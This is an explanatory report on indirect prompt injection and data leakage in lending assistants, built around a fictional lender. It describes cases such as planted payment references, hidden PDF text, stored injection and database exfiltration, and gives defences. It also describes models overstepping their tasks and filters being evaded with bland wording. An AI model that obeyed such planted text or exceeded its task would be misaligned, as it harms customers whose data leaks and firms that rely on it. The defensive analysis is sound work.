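# Indirect prompt injection and customer data leakage in banking and lending assistants

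## How a lending assistant works and why hidden text can steer it

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Without breaking into the software, the attacker writes instructions into something it will later process, such as an e-mail, a web page or a scanned letter. The model may then follow those instructions as if its operator had given them. Banks and lenders are natural targets because much of what they process comes from outsiders (application forms, payslips, employers' letters, payment references) and sits next to the financial details of people who did not write it.

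Chatbots in finance predate language models. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used them, though much of the industry then relied on menus and keyword rules. Capital One claimed that its chatbot, Eno, could already pay a bill, update personal information and add an authorised user to an account. Morgan Stanley was testing a GPT-4 chatbot to give its financial advisers scripts. "Assistant" here means a language-model application that answers a financial firm's customers or staff using the firm's records and tools.

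Fernhill Loans is a fictional lender with 40,000 open applications and two assistants. The customer assistant answers applicants in Fernhill's app. The staff-side assistant answers underwriters, the employees who assess applications, and can open any of the 40,000 files. Fernhill gave both assistants the same four tools, which are functions the model can call by name. One looks up an application, one sends e-mail, one changes an applicant's contact details, and one submits a file for decision.

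### The path of one question

Irene Pask has applied to Fernhill for a loan. She logs in to the app and asks whether her payslip has arrived and when she will hear back.

Ordinary software receives her message first. It identifies her from her login and fetches anything that may be relevant to her question: the status of her application, the text of her form, the payslip she uploaded, and an e-mail from her employer's payroll office confirming her salary. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, which *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a paper on privacy in document retrieval, defines as conditioning a model on documents fetched from an external store at the time of use.

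The software then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. Fernhill's instructions usually come first (be polite, discuss only this applicant's file, never promise an approval). Pask's message follows, with the earlier turns of the conversation and the fetched records. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, noted that developers built on the early model GPT-3 just by joining strings of text end to end. Later interfaces accept the pieces separately and label each one, but the model still receives them as a single sequence.

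The model produces its output from that sequence one token, meaning a word or a fragment of a word, at a time. The output may be prose for Pask or a structured request for a tool, with the name of the function and the details filled in. Fernhill's software, not the model, runs the function, using Fernhill's credentials. It then appends the result to the context and starts the model again, so each pass runs over a longer context. If the payslip lacks a page, for example, the model might call the look-up tool, which returns the gap, then call the e-mail tool to ask Pask for the missing page, and only then write her a reply.

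Anything the software fetches therefore joins the same context as Fernhill's instructions, and any resulting tool call carries Fernhill's authority, no matter who wrote the text that triggered it. This makes the payroll office's e-mail the item to worry about, because it is outside text, meaning text in the context that someone other than the firm or the current user wrote or could have altered. What counts as outside text depends on who the current user is. When an underwriter opens Pask's file through the staff-side assistant, the underwriter is the current user, so everything Pask typed into her own application form is also outside text.

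### Direct and indirect injection

The name "prompt injection" also comes from Willison's post of 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had published examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate whatever a user typed. When the user typed an instruction, the model followed it instead of translating it, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. Willison argued that this was a security hole because people were already building products this way. In this type of attack, called direct prompt injection, the person in the conversation types the malicious instructions.

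Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, dropped the assumption that the attacker and the user are the same person. If an application retrieves text, an attacker can put instructions where the application is likely to pick them up, without ever opening it. They demonstrated this attack, called indirect prompt injection, on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they built for the purpose. Some of their delivery methods are passive, such as putting the instructions on a web page that a search will turn up, and others are active, such as e-mailing them to someone whose assistant handles mail. They also found that text invisible to a person viewing a page could still reach the model and affect it.

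Active delivery is easy against a lender. Anyone can send Fernhill an e-mail about an application, and dealing with such e-mail is Fernhill's job. In a borderline case that Greshake and colleagues describe, an attacker persuades a user to copy and paste the attacker's text into the chat. The text then arrives as the customer's own message, but it still counts as outside text because somebody else wrote it.

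### Why models do not reliably keep instructions and records apart

Outside text can steer a model even when nobody means any harm. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated e-mail client running on a small Microsoft model. The model's instructions were to summarise the user's mail and never to act on requests inside it. When one of the user's colleagues, who was planning a team event, wrote to ask the user for a confirmation, the model treated the request as an instruction to itself and called the function that sends e-mail.

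They go on to define the missing property. Write *g*(*s*, *d*) for the model's output when it receives an instruction *s* and some data *d*, and let *x* be a probe, a short extra task. The separation score is

$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)\,\big]$$

where *D* measures how far apart two distributions of outputs are, and the expectation runs over many combinations of instruction, data and probe. In the first term the probe sits in the data, where the model should only process it. In the second it sits among the instructions, where the model should carry it out. A model that merely glues its two inputs together behaves identically in both cases and scores zero.

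To estimate the score from outputs alone, Zverev and colleagues used probes whose answers would show that the model had acted on them. In one, the model must judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the passage ends with a question about the name for a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question when it should only have judged the passage's tone. Across 9,160 such items, none of the models they tested achieved high separation. Those models are now old and their scores are mostly of historical interest, but the definition still matches exactly what a lender would want, which is for a sentence in a payslip to have a different effect from the same sentence in Fernhill's instructions.

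*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that developers use special markers to divide the single stream of tokens into roles, such as the developer's text, the user's text, the model's own words and the output of tools. Developer text outranks user text, and the model should use tool output as information without following instructions in it. Training encourages the model to respect this ranking, but nothing enforces it the way an operating system enforces a file permission.

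Ye and colleagues measured how strongly the markers affect a model's internal processing. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the different markers, then trained small classifiers to detect from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because only the markers varied, the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect on the activations. The researchers then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output and found that the text's style outweighed its new label. The classifiers gave the text a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, depending on the model, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

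How strongly a command registers as user text is also linked to whether the agent follows it. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the injected command worked 2% of the time when it registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. A letter in Pask's file that happens to sound like a customer talking to an assistant may therefore gain some of a customer's authority, whatever marker surrounds it. The same study also found that the further down a long block of developer instructions a passage stood, the less it registered as developer text. This should concern compliance departments, because a rule on the fourth page of Fernhill's instructions probably carries less weight than one at the top.

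This evidence comes from classifiers run on four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may represent roles more cleanly. The defences that vendors have trained into their models also have some effect. In a separate test, plain injected commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one. It is unclear whether models resist these commands because they recognise that the commands came from a document, or because they recognise a kind of command they met in training. Ye and colleagues think their results point to the second explanation, partly because the same command succeeded in 56 to 70% of attempts once they added forged reasoning that justified obeying it, written in the style of the model's own. If they are right, a lender should expect its assistant to resist familiar attacks well and new ones much less well.

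### Where the comparison with SQL injection holds and where it fails

Security engineers tend to recognise this as a version of SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If Fernhill's website builds a query by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor types in the surname box, a visitor can type something that ends the intended command and begins another. Willison drew the parallel in 2022, and it accurately describes how the vulnerability arises. In both cases, a developer joins trusted and untrusted text, and a program with more privileges than the attacker acts on the result. The damage depends on what that program is allowed to do.

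Unlike prompt injection, SQL injection has a dependable fix, the parameterised query. The website sends the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, and the database never interprets the entry as a command. In his original post, Willison hoped models could work the same way, with instructions in one slot and data in another. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. In April 2023 he added a note to the original post saying that separate slots looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current language model architectures.

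In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. Databases are designed to handle instructions and data differently, but in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark the data or train the model to favour its instructions, but these techniques add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. The danger is that an engineer who believes the comparison will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, install something that resembles one, and assume the problem is solved.

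David C prefers a different concept from computer security, the confused deputy. This is a program with privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on that party's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The designer should therefore assume that an attacker may gain the use of every tool the model can call, and ask what the worst result would be. At Fernhill, that means asking what a stranger could do with the e-mail tool and access to the files. If the answer is intolerable, David C says, the job may not suit a language model.

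Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data may not be enough. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe messages that are dangerous because of a factual claim they make. Suppose a broker asks Fernhill for Pask's file and states that she has agreed to its release. The request is legitimate only if she has agreed. If the assistant ignores all such statements, it will fail the many applicants who do use brokers, but if it believes them, it will give files to anyone who makes the claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can block every attack of this sort without also blocking some legitimate requests.

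Their own experiment supports a slightly different worry, that a model may exceed the user's request even when an e-mail claims no authority for it to do so. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, only to summarise some mail. It also sent a reply in 54% of cases where the e-mail falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to do so, and in 50% of cases where the e-mail made no such claim, so the false claim seems to have made little difference. The impossibility argument depends on the assistant having no way to check what it reads, but lenders often have one. Fernhill keeps a record of who may act for each applicant, and ordinary software can consult it. The argument is strongest where no such record exists.

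### What counts as a leak

Contextual data leakage is the disclosure of data that an assistant holds, or can fetch at run time, to someone not entitled to it. It differs from the leakage of data that a model memorised in training, which can occur even when the model is not connected to any records. The difficult part of the definition is deciding who is entitled to the data. Secrecy cannot be the test, because lending consists largely of passing personal financial information from one party to another.

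In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, with no presumption against sharing. Landlords, for instance, expect tenants to disclose their finances, and this doesn't violate anyone's privacy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting. Five things describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, which Nissenbaum calls the "transmission principle". The most familiar transmission principle is "with consent", and *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) adds "with authorization" and "with notice" among many other possibilities.

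Here are two flows at Fernhill.

| | Proper flow | Improper flow |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Staff-side assistant | Staff-side assistant |
| Recipient | The underwriter handling Pask's application | An e-mail address in another applicant's letter |
| Subject | Pask | Pask |
| Type of information | Her salary | Her salary |
| Terms | She supplied it so that Fernhill could assess her loan | None: she did not agree, and no rule requires it |

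Three of the five rows are the same for both flows. A rule based only on the type of information, such as "never disclose a salary", would stop the underwriter from working, and a rule based only on the sender would allow both flows. The recipient's role matters as well as their name. If the same underwriter looks up a neighbour's salary out of curiosity, the flow is improper even though the data went to a Fernhill employee.

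Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the five parameters from disclosures to actions. A lender needs this extension because three of Fernhill's four tools do something other than look up data. For example, a letter from an employer might include a request that Fernhill replace Pask's telephone number. Fernhill could do so without revealing anything, but the change would still be improper, because an employer has no authority over an applicant's contact details and Fernhill's next security code could go to a stranger.

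### Who attacks whom

An attacker can stand in three positions relative to Fernhill's assistants, and the position determines who gets hurt and how much is within reach.

An honest customer may ask an ordinary question that leads the assistant to fetch a record written by an attacker. The payment-reference attack in the next section works this way. In the simplest case, the attacker reaches only that customer's data, because the conversation belongs to one customer. The attacker may instead want to influence what the customer chooses. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers who could write only their own product's description and could see nothing about the user. Instructions in that description led the user's assistant, running on GPT-5, to promote the product with reasons drawn from the user's private circumstances. Compared with neutral descriptions,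 the share of simulated users who chose the product rose by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points across three test environments. Real customers may be harder to persuade. In lending, a debt-consolidation firm could get a letter into Pask's file that leads Fernhill's assistant to recommend the firm's loan to her, citing her actual debts. The assistant would then have misled her without leaking any information.

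A staff-side assistant may instead read text written by an attacker, who can be any applicant because the assistant reads application forms and uploads. David C's example of indirect injection works the same way: a job candidate hides text in a CV, and the recruiter's system treats it as an instruction to approve the candidate. At Fernhill, when an underwriter asks for a summary of the file, the assistant reads the hidden text in a conversation where it can also open 40,000 other files. The victims may be people who have never heard of the attacker, or Fernhill itself. Greshake and colleagues list false summaries among the threats, and an underwriter who reads a falsely clean summary may pass a file they would otherwise have queried.

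The attacker may instead talk to the customer assistant directly, as an applicant or under a stolen login. This is called direct injection. In 2023, the CFPB warned that scammers could program one chatbot to phish another for personal information. If the assistant's look-up function accepts any application number, the attacker can try to obtain other people's files, but if it returns only the file that belongs to the login, they can extract at most that one. Direct attackers have the advantage of seeing each reply, so they can rephrase and try again.

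An attacker who types instructions directly into the assistant sees the data if the attack works, because the reply goes to them. An attacker who plants text in a file is usually absent when the model processes it, so they need an exit route, meaning any way for data to pass from the assistant to them. Fernhill's e-mail tool is an obvious one. Without an exit route, planted text can still distort a summary or trigger a change of contact details, but it cannot get Pask's salary to the attacker.

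## Finding every place where outsiders' text reaches the model

Every indirect attack starts with text in the model's context, so whoever secures Fernhill's assistants first needs a list of the fields whose text can reach it. Firms usually have a list of systems already (the application database, the mailbox, the document store), but the inventory needs a row for each field. A single application record contains both a loan amount, which accepts only digits, and a box headed "anything else we should know", where an applicant can write at length.

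Published lists are a reasonable start. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists e-mails, feedback forms, market reports and uploaded documents as ways for outsiders' text to reach the model, and includes loan processing among the decisions that planted text could bias. But its examples are hypothetical, and a general list can't cover what Fernhill's software fetches. The team gets a more reliable list by logging the complete context the model receives for a few hundred ordinary questions to both assistants, then tracing each passage to the record it came from.

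For each field, the team records who can write it, how long it may be, how difficult it is to write, who later reads it and whether the task needs it. The writer is the original author, even if someone else last saved the text. Difficulty includes money, effort and the risk of getting caught. The later reader matters because the model has far more access in an underwriter's conversation than in an applicant's. Need varies by task, since an underwriter may want text that is irrelevant to Pask's question about her payslip.

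Here are seven of Fernhill's rows. Fernhill checks applicants' income by importing their recent bank transactions, with their permission, and these include payment references.

| Field | Who can write it | Maximum length | Cost to write | Who reads it later | Does the task need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment reference | Anyone with the applicant's account number | 140 characters | A cent or two | Applicant, underwriter | Rarely: date, amount and payer usually suffice |
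| Employer name | Applicant | 100 characters | Nothing | Underwriter | Yes, but an entry from the company register would do |
| Address | Applicant | 250 characters | Nothing | Applicant, underwriter | No: ordinary software checks it |
| "Anything else we should know" | Applicant or broker | 2,000 characters | Nothing | Underwriter | For assessing the loan, yes; for status questions, no |
| Uploaded bank statement | Applicant, and anyone who has sent the applicant money | No practical limit | A cent or two at most | Underwriter | Only the figures |
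| Support e-mail | Anyone | No practical limit | Nothing | Applicant, support staff, underwriter | Only when someone is dealing with it |
| Case note | Staff, and anyone whose words they paste in | 5,000 characters | Getting an employee to copy something | Every employee who opens the file | Recent notes only |

The 140-character limit is the real limit for references in SEPA, the European scheme for euro transfers, according to Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS*, which describes a script attack on a business bank's assistant. The other limits are Fernhill's own. A short field is safer than a long one, but an attacker can send several transfers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a web page that split a command across several elements. A script that checks each element separately might find nothing wrong, but a model would read them together. The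 risk therefore depends on the total amount of text an outsider can get into one context.

The bank statement is the easiest row to get wrong, because even a genuine statement can contain a stranger's text. Statements reproduce payment references, so a stranger who sends Pask two cents can add a line to hers. A team might miss this if it assumes that only the applicant could tamper with a statement, and therefore trusts any that comes straight from the bank. If Fernhill drops references from the imported transactions but still passes whole statements to the model, the same text gets in anyway.

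### The two-cent transfer

Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI assistants, showed in 2026 what an attacker can do with a payment reference. It was testing the assistant in a European bank's app.

The attacker sends the customer €0.02 and writes malicious instructions in the transfer's description. This requires no malware or access to the customer's phone. When the customer later asks the assistant for their recent transactions, the bank's software fetches them, including the attacker's, and adds them to the model's context. The model follows the planted instructions, and the assistant shows the customer a fake request from the bank to reauthenticate. The request can cite the customer's real transactions. Even someone who distrusts links in emails may well believe it, because it appears in the bank's own app in answer to their question.

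The bank already had filters, and Blue41 shows that a crude injection is easy to catch, but this text avoided the stock phrases and resembled ordinary transaction data. It became dangerous only when the software added it to the model's context and the model generated an answer from it, so a filter that inspected only the description had little evidence of an attack. Positive Security similarly found that a blunt order to the assistant in an uploaded PDF triggered the safeguards more easily than a mildly worded request.

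The main text of Blue41's account gives the amount as €0.02, but a caption gives €0.01. The account now refers only to "a leading European bank". *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026), a copy of the post on another site, names Bunq and has €0.02 in the caption. Petkov's *Untrusted Context Belongs in a Tool Call* also names Bunq, but it retells Blue41's story. The bank is therefore probably Bunq, but this is unconfirmed. The identification seems to rest on Blue41 alone, and the current account includes no statement from the bank.

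Blue41 also has a commercial interest in the case, because it sells the monitoring it recommends. It doesn't identify the model or the filters, or report that any real customer was deceived. The mechanism is hardly in doubt, because Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it in 2023, but Blue41 doesn't report how often the attack worked, so the case can't be used to estimate how often such attacks would succeed. The remedies Blue41 discussed with the bank included exposing fewer transaction fields, separating data from instructions, restricting outbound links and monitoring the assistant. It says joint tests confirmed the bank's fixes.

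Petkov, who sells a chatbot platform, thinks the bank's mistake was to put outside text in a part of the model's input meant for instructions. He would deliver that text only as the result of a tool call, though he doesn't claim this is a complete fix. Blue41 doesn't specify where the bank put the transactions, so his diagnosis is partly a guess. The relabelling experiment by Ye and colleagues also suggests labelling the text as a tool result would help less than he hopes.

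### Text that people do not see

An attacker can hide instructions more easily in a document than in a payment reference, which a customer could in principle read. A person sees the document's rendered page, but the model often receives text that software has extracted from the file, and the two can differ.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists many ways to hide text in PDFs and web pages. An attacker can make the text the same colour as the background, shrink it until nobody notices it, put it behind an image or off the edge of the page, or use a font that draws a different character from the one stored in the file. Word files can contain text formatted as "hidden", which ChatGPT can still read and act on, according to Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*. Files also carry metadata, such as a title, an author and comments, which some software passes to the model. E-mails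 can hide text too. In a laboratory test, Gibney used invisible text in an e-mail to take over a summariser that had no safeguards (*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*).

Extraction programs also differ in which text they extract from the same file. The common tool pdftotext skips text in switched-off layers and text outside the page's outermost boundary, but Murray reports that ChatGPT could read both. If a Fernhill engineer checks a suspicious statement with one program and the assistant uses another, the engineer may clear a file that contains an attack. The inventory should therefore record which extractor handles each type of document.

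Flattening a PDF to plain text can also discard the positions, colours and rendering settings that show text was hidden from human readers. A filter that runs afterwards cannot use that evidence. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated a test set of 29,322 PDFs, including invoices and forms, and planted hidden instructions in a third of them. The text filter they tested on extracted text alone had low recall, meaning it missed many of the hidden instructions. Fernhill should inspect the original file before flattening it.

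The model may lose useful clues too. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) took 100 distinct injections from real web pages and had 13 models summarise the pages in several formats. The models followed the injected text in 3.9% of trials with plain text, compared with 1.1% with either the page's HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page. The HTML figure makes the models look safer than they are, because a fifth of those trials ended in errors, which the researchers attribute to pages too long for some models. Only 3.5% of the snapshot trials failed, so the comparison between snapshots and plain text is more convincing. It suggests that signs of layout help a model discount planted text.

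Fernhill can also search for hidden text directly. Murray's tool takes a block of text from the file, renders the part of the page where it should appear, and runs character recognition on the image. Any word that is in the file but not in the image is evidence of hidden text, whatever method the attacker used. The tool caught the hidden text in all 26 documents Murray made to test it, with a false alarm rate of about one in a thousand. To save time, it runs this comparison only on passages that resemble known malicious prompts, and its default list has just ten phrases, so it could miss text as bland as Blue41's. Payslips and bank statements are short enough that Fernhill could probably compare every block.

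A stricter option is to give the model only the text that recognition software extracts from the rendered page, so that the model and the underwriter work from nearly the same words. This would introduce errors on poor scans, and visible instructions would still reach the model. Recognition software can also pick up text that people would miss. Murray had to blur low-contrast areas because his software could read almost-white text on a white page.

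### Text that waits

Fernhill keeps what people send it, which makes stored injection possible. In stored injection, text entered today takes effect when another person's assistant reads it, perhaps weeks later. Blue41's transfer was a small-scale example, since the text sat in the customer's history until they asked about it.

Suppose an applicant fills in the "anything else we should know" field with text asking any assistant that reads it to look up other applicants. The applicant's own chats with the customer assistant go normally, because that assistant never fetches the field. Six weeks after the applicant logs out, an underwriter opens the file and makes a routine request for a summary from the staff-side assistant. That assistant reads the applicant's text in a conversation where it has access to 40,000 files.

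Scanning text only when it arrives is therefore not enough. The same text can be harmless on arrival and dangerous later, because between March and April Fernhill may have given the staff-side assistant a new tool or connected it to a field that no assistant used to read.

Outside text also spreads into Fernhill's own records. If the underwriter saves the assistant's summary as a case note, and the summary contains part of the planted instruction, that part is now in a field whose recorded author is a Fernhill employee. Fernhill should therefore record alongside each note which outside text went into it, and treat the note as outside text too. If someone later finds the attack, Fernhill can use the same record to identify which copies to delete.

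Planted text on the public web can last a long time. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on web pages in October 2025, then looked up archived copies of those pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. That figure is not a one-year survival rate, because the sample leaves out injections that site owners removed before October. When the researchers rechecked the injections in ordinary page elements in January 2026, about a third were gone. I expect text in loan files to last longer, since people rarely edit a closed application.

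### What researchers have found in the wild

Most of the public evidence comes from web pages, and some of it is weaker in the original report than in later accounts. PowerDMARC, which sells e-mail security, warns that hackers are placing instructions in "routine documents to hijack financial AI assistants", and cites one that demands a $5,000 payment. That example comes from Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for the security company Forcepoint. The text was in an HTML comment on a web page, with a PayPal link and steps for confirming the payment. Sewani infers from these details that whoever wrote it meant it for immediate use, but he identifies no victim and no completed payment. Unit 42 reported a $5,000 PayPal instruction on the same website, so the two reports are best counted as one sighting.

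Unit 42 also found pages with text meant to make an AI agent subscribe to a paid plan, donate money or buy running shoes. It rates all of these as high severity based on the action requested, because it had little information about which attempts worked. There are also signs of more organised fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns, one of them a payment scam disguised as software documentation.

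Attempts to steal data seem to be rare on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 injections, of which 87% were invisible to people. Only 13 sought to extract data, and nine of those asked for the assistant's own instructions. The 13 mainly targeted customer-support assistants, which makes them relevant to lenders. Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks and attempts to influence search results, with a few crude attempts at data theft. It reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026 but gave no counts, so the rise could be from a very low base.

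These searches are weak evidence about what lenders' records contain, because they covered only known phrases on public pages and could not include payment feeds, mailboxes or loan files. They would probably also have missed text written to blend in, like Blue41's. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on banking websites, but a bank with a clean website can still receive a malicious payslip.

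Recruitment is a closer comparison, because job applicants also upload documents about themselves in the hope of a favourable decision. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes a study in which at least 1% of about 200,000 real résumés contained hidden instructions. Search Engine Journal reports that a Stanford researcher found white 2.25-point text in several applications for a laboratory job in July 2026. Some of it told the AI not to reveal that the instruction existed. At a rate of 1%, Fernhill would have 400 such files among its 40,000. The real figure is probably lower, because hiding instructions in a loan application looks much more like fraud, and because Duke links the trend in résumés to tutorials and templates for job seekers. Even so, the résumé findings are the best available reason not to assume that Fernhill has no such files.

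Hidden instructions to AI models have been found in at least one financial document. The blogger richturrin's *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack Buried in a Bank Tokenized Deposits* describes a report on digital bank deposits that contained transparent text asking AI summarisers to recommend RWA.io, the company that published it. A researcher at a Korean payments institute noticed the text after converting the file. When richturrin asked four assistants to name the leading source in the field, two named RWA.io without comment, a third named it but warned of the hidden text, and the fourth named something else. He didn't test a copy without the hidden text, and an assistant reading RWA.io's own report might have named the company anyway. RWA.io's chief executive said the company had been unaware of the text.

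The case most relevant to Fernhill would be a bank statement with hidden instructions for the assistant to mark identity checks as complete and release the money. FinBox, a lending-technology company, describes this attack, but only as a scenario. In their first-hand reports, Unit 42, Forcepoint and Google don't identify any lender or bank customer who lost money or data.

### Leaving fields out

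Blue41's first recommendation is to withhold any field that the task doesn't need. This works however vulnerable the model is, because text that never enters the context cannot influence it. When Pask asks whether her payslip has arrived, the software can fetch just the list of documents received and the status of her application, without the payslip's contents, her address or the payroll office's e-mail.

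Each removal makes the assistant less useful. Without payment references, it can tell Pask that €600 arrived on Tuesday, but it may not be able to identify the payment as a refund or a friend's share of the rent, and it can't find a payment by its invoice number. Without the free-text box, an underwriter's summary may leave out the applicant's explanation for a missed payment, which could be the most useful sentence in the file.

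Fernhill can recover some of this. The assistant can identify a transaction by number and let the app print the reference straight from the database, so Pask sees it without the model reading it. For employers, the software can match the typed name to the company register and pass on the register's version. For bank statements, it can extract the salary and regular outgoings and pass on only numeric values. The software can also fetch references only when a customer asks about them, which reduces exposure, but the attack is still possible whenever someone asks. Other fields have to stay, because an assistant that answers support e-mails must read them, and Fernhill has to assume that some will be hostile.

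### Signs of an incomplete inventory

A simple way for Fernhill to find paths that nobody recorded is to create test applications, put a different made-up word in each field an outsider can fill in, and search the logged contexts for those words over the following weeks. Such a path exists if, for example, the word from the address box turns up in a case note or in a conversation about another applicant.

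The table itself may also show signs of mistakes. If it lists only the boxes on Fernhill's forms, it probably lacks file names, e-mail subject lines, senders' display names and error messages that repeat what a user typed. If it gives "staff" as the only author of case notes, nobody has asked what staff paste into them. A "yes" in every row of the last column suggests that the team copied the existing design without questioning it. A single table for both assistants almost certainly lists the wrong readers. The date is also worth checking, because any new data feed or extraction program can add outside text. Fernhill should require an updated inventory before either goes live.

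## Limiting each conversation to one customer's records

Leaving fields out of the context gives an attacker fewer places to plant text, but Fernhill can't leave out all of them, so an attack may still steer the model. How much can leak then depends on what the model can fetch. The customer assistant might be able to fetch all 40,000 applications or only the logged-in customer's, depending on decisions that have little to do with the model.

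### How other customers' records come within reach

The problem usually starts with a shared service account. Because the assistant has to serve every applicant, the simplest design gives its software one database login that can read every row. Queries made for Pask and queries made for a stranger then arrive under the same login, so the database has no basis for treating them differently.

A look-up tool that accepts any application number gives the model access to every applicant's file. If Pask's application is number 20417, the model normally enters 20417, but if somebody gets it to enter 20418, the tool returns the next applicant's file.

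Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) demonstrates this flaw. Tenable, a security company, used Microsoft's no-code tool for building agents to create a travel-booking agent with invented customers and card details. It chose a function that fetches a single reservation, expecting this to confine each user to one record. When a tester asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran the function repeatedly and returned the card details for all three. The function limited each call to one record but did not restrict whose record it fetched. The agent also had restrictive instructions, and it refused to list its tools until the tester disguised the request as instructions, but it returned the card details when asked openly. This was a direct attack on a mock-up, but other developers could easily make the same mistake.

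AppSec Labs, a security firm, found that the model in a client's working customer-support chatbot wrote its own web requests to the client's internal systems, and the server carried them out with no access check. The server would accept a request for one user's details or an administrative request to export every user.

Free-form database queries are just as dangerous. Pandya (2024), in *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot*, describes a test he did for the security company Synack. The login page accepted any username and led to a chatbot that answered questions about employees by writing and running SQL. Pandya asked it to run his own queries, which returned the name of its database account, a list of tables, and ten rows from a table of people. He then stopped and reported the problem, and later found that he could also read files on the server. This was another direct attack, and the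 data belonged to employees, but a lender's chatbot with the same design would expose borrowers' data.

A document index can mix up customers' records even without an attack. To search uploaded documents by meaning, software typically cuts them into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers, and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Payslips from the same employer have almost identical wording. If Fernhill keeps all applicants' documents in one index without access permissions, a question about Pask's payslip may bring back a colleague's, and the model cannot reliably detect the error.

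Memory and caches can also carry one customer's information into another's conversation. Some assistants save notes from one conversation for use in later ones, and if all customers share a single store, it will eventually supply one customer's notes to another. A cache saves a finished answer so that the software can reuse it when someone asks a similar question, but two applicants who both ask "Has my payslip arrived?" may need different answers. In an early hypothetical example from IBM, a bank's virtual agent reveals confidential information because its software reuses sessions between customers to improve performance. Bugs in conventional software also cause such leaks. Duranton and Lyon (2025) recall that in March 2023 a bug in an open-source library exposed ChatGPT users' payment information by sending confirmation e-mails to the wrong people.

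### The confused deputy

Most of these designs have a flaw that programmers knew about long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the billing records.

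Hardy doesn't blame the code that wrote the output, because it was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler extra permission. The compiler had authority from both the user and Tymshare, but no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. This made it a confused deputy, a term David C applies to language models.

Fernhill's look-up tool has the same problem. Pask is authorized to see only her own application, but the service account can read all 40,000. When the model requests number 20418 during her conversation, the tool should apply Pask's authority and refuse, but it applies the service account's and returns the record. The language model makes this worse because it is so easy to manipulate, but the tool would be unsafe whichever program chose the number.

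Hardy also explains why a list of forbidden names is a poor fix. The compiler could have checked for the billing file, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the check whenever Tymshare added another. He preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler the capability for one of their own files. They can't direct the output to the billing file because they don't have a capability for it.

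A 2025 demonstration involving Supabase, which provides databases to software developers, shows a confused deputy under indirect attack. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) reports the scenario, which comes from the security company General Analysis. A developer connects Cursor, an AI code editor, to a Supabase database and asks it to list the latest support tickets. An attacker posing as a customer has put instructions in one of the tickets. Cursor follows them, reads a private table, and copies its contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

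Pomerium, a vendor of access controls, describes three roles with access to this database. The customer could only create a ticket and add messages to it. A human support agent could read and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables. The developer's agent used a key that exempted it from row-level security, the database's rules about which rows each role may read. The attacker's text therefore exposed no data until someone with far more access asked a model to read it. If an assistant had opened the same ticket with the support agent's permissions, it could not have read the private table.

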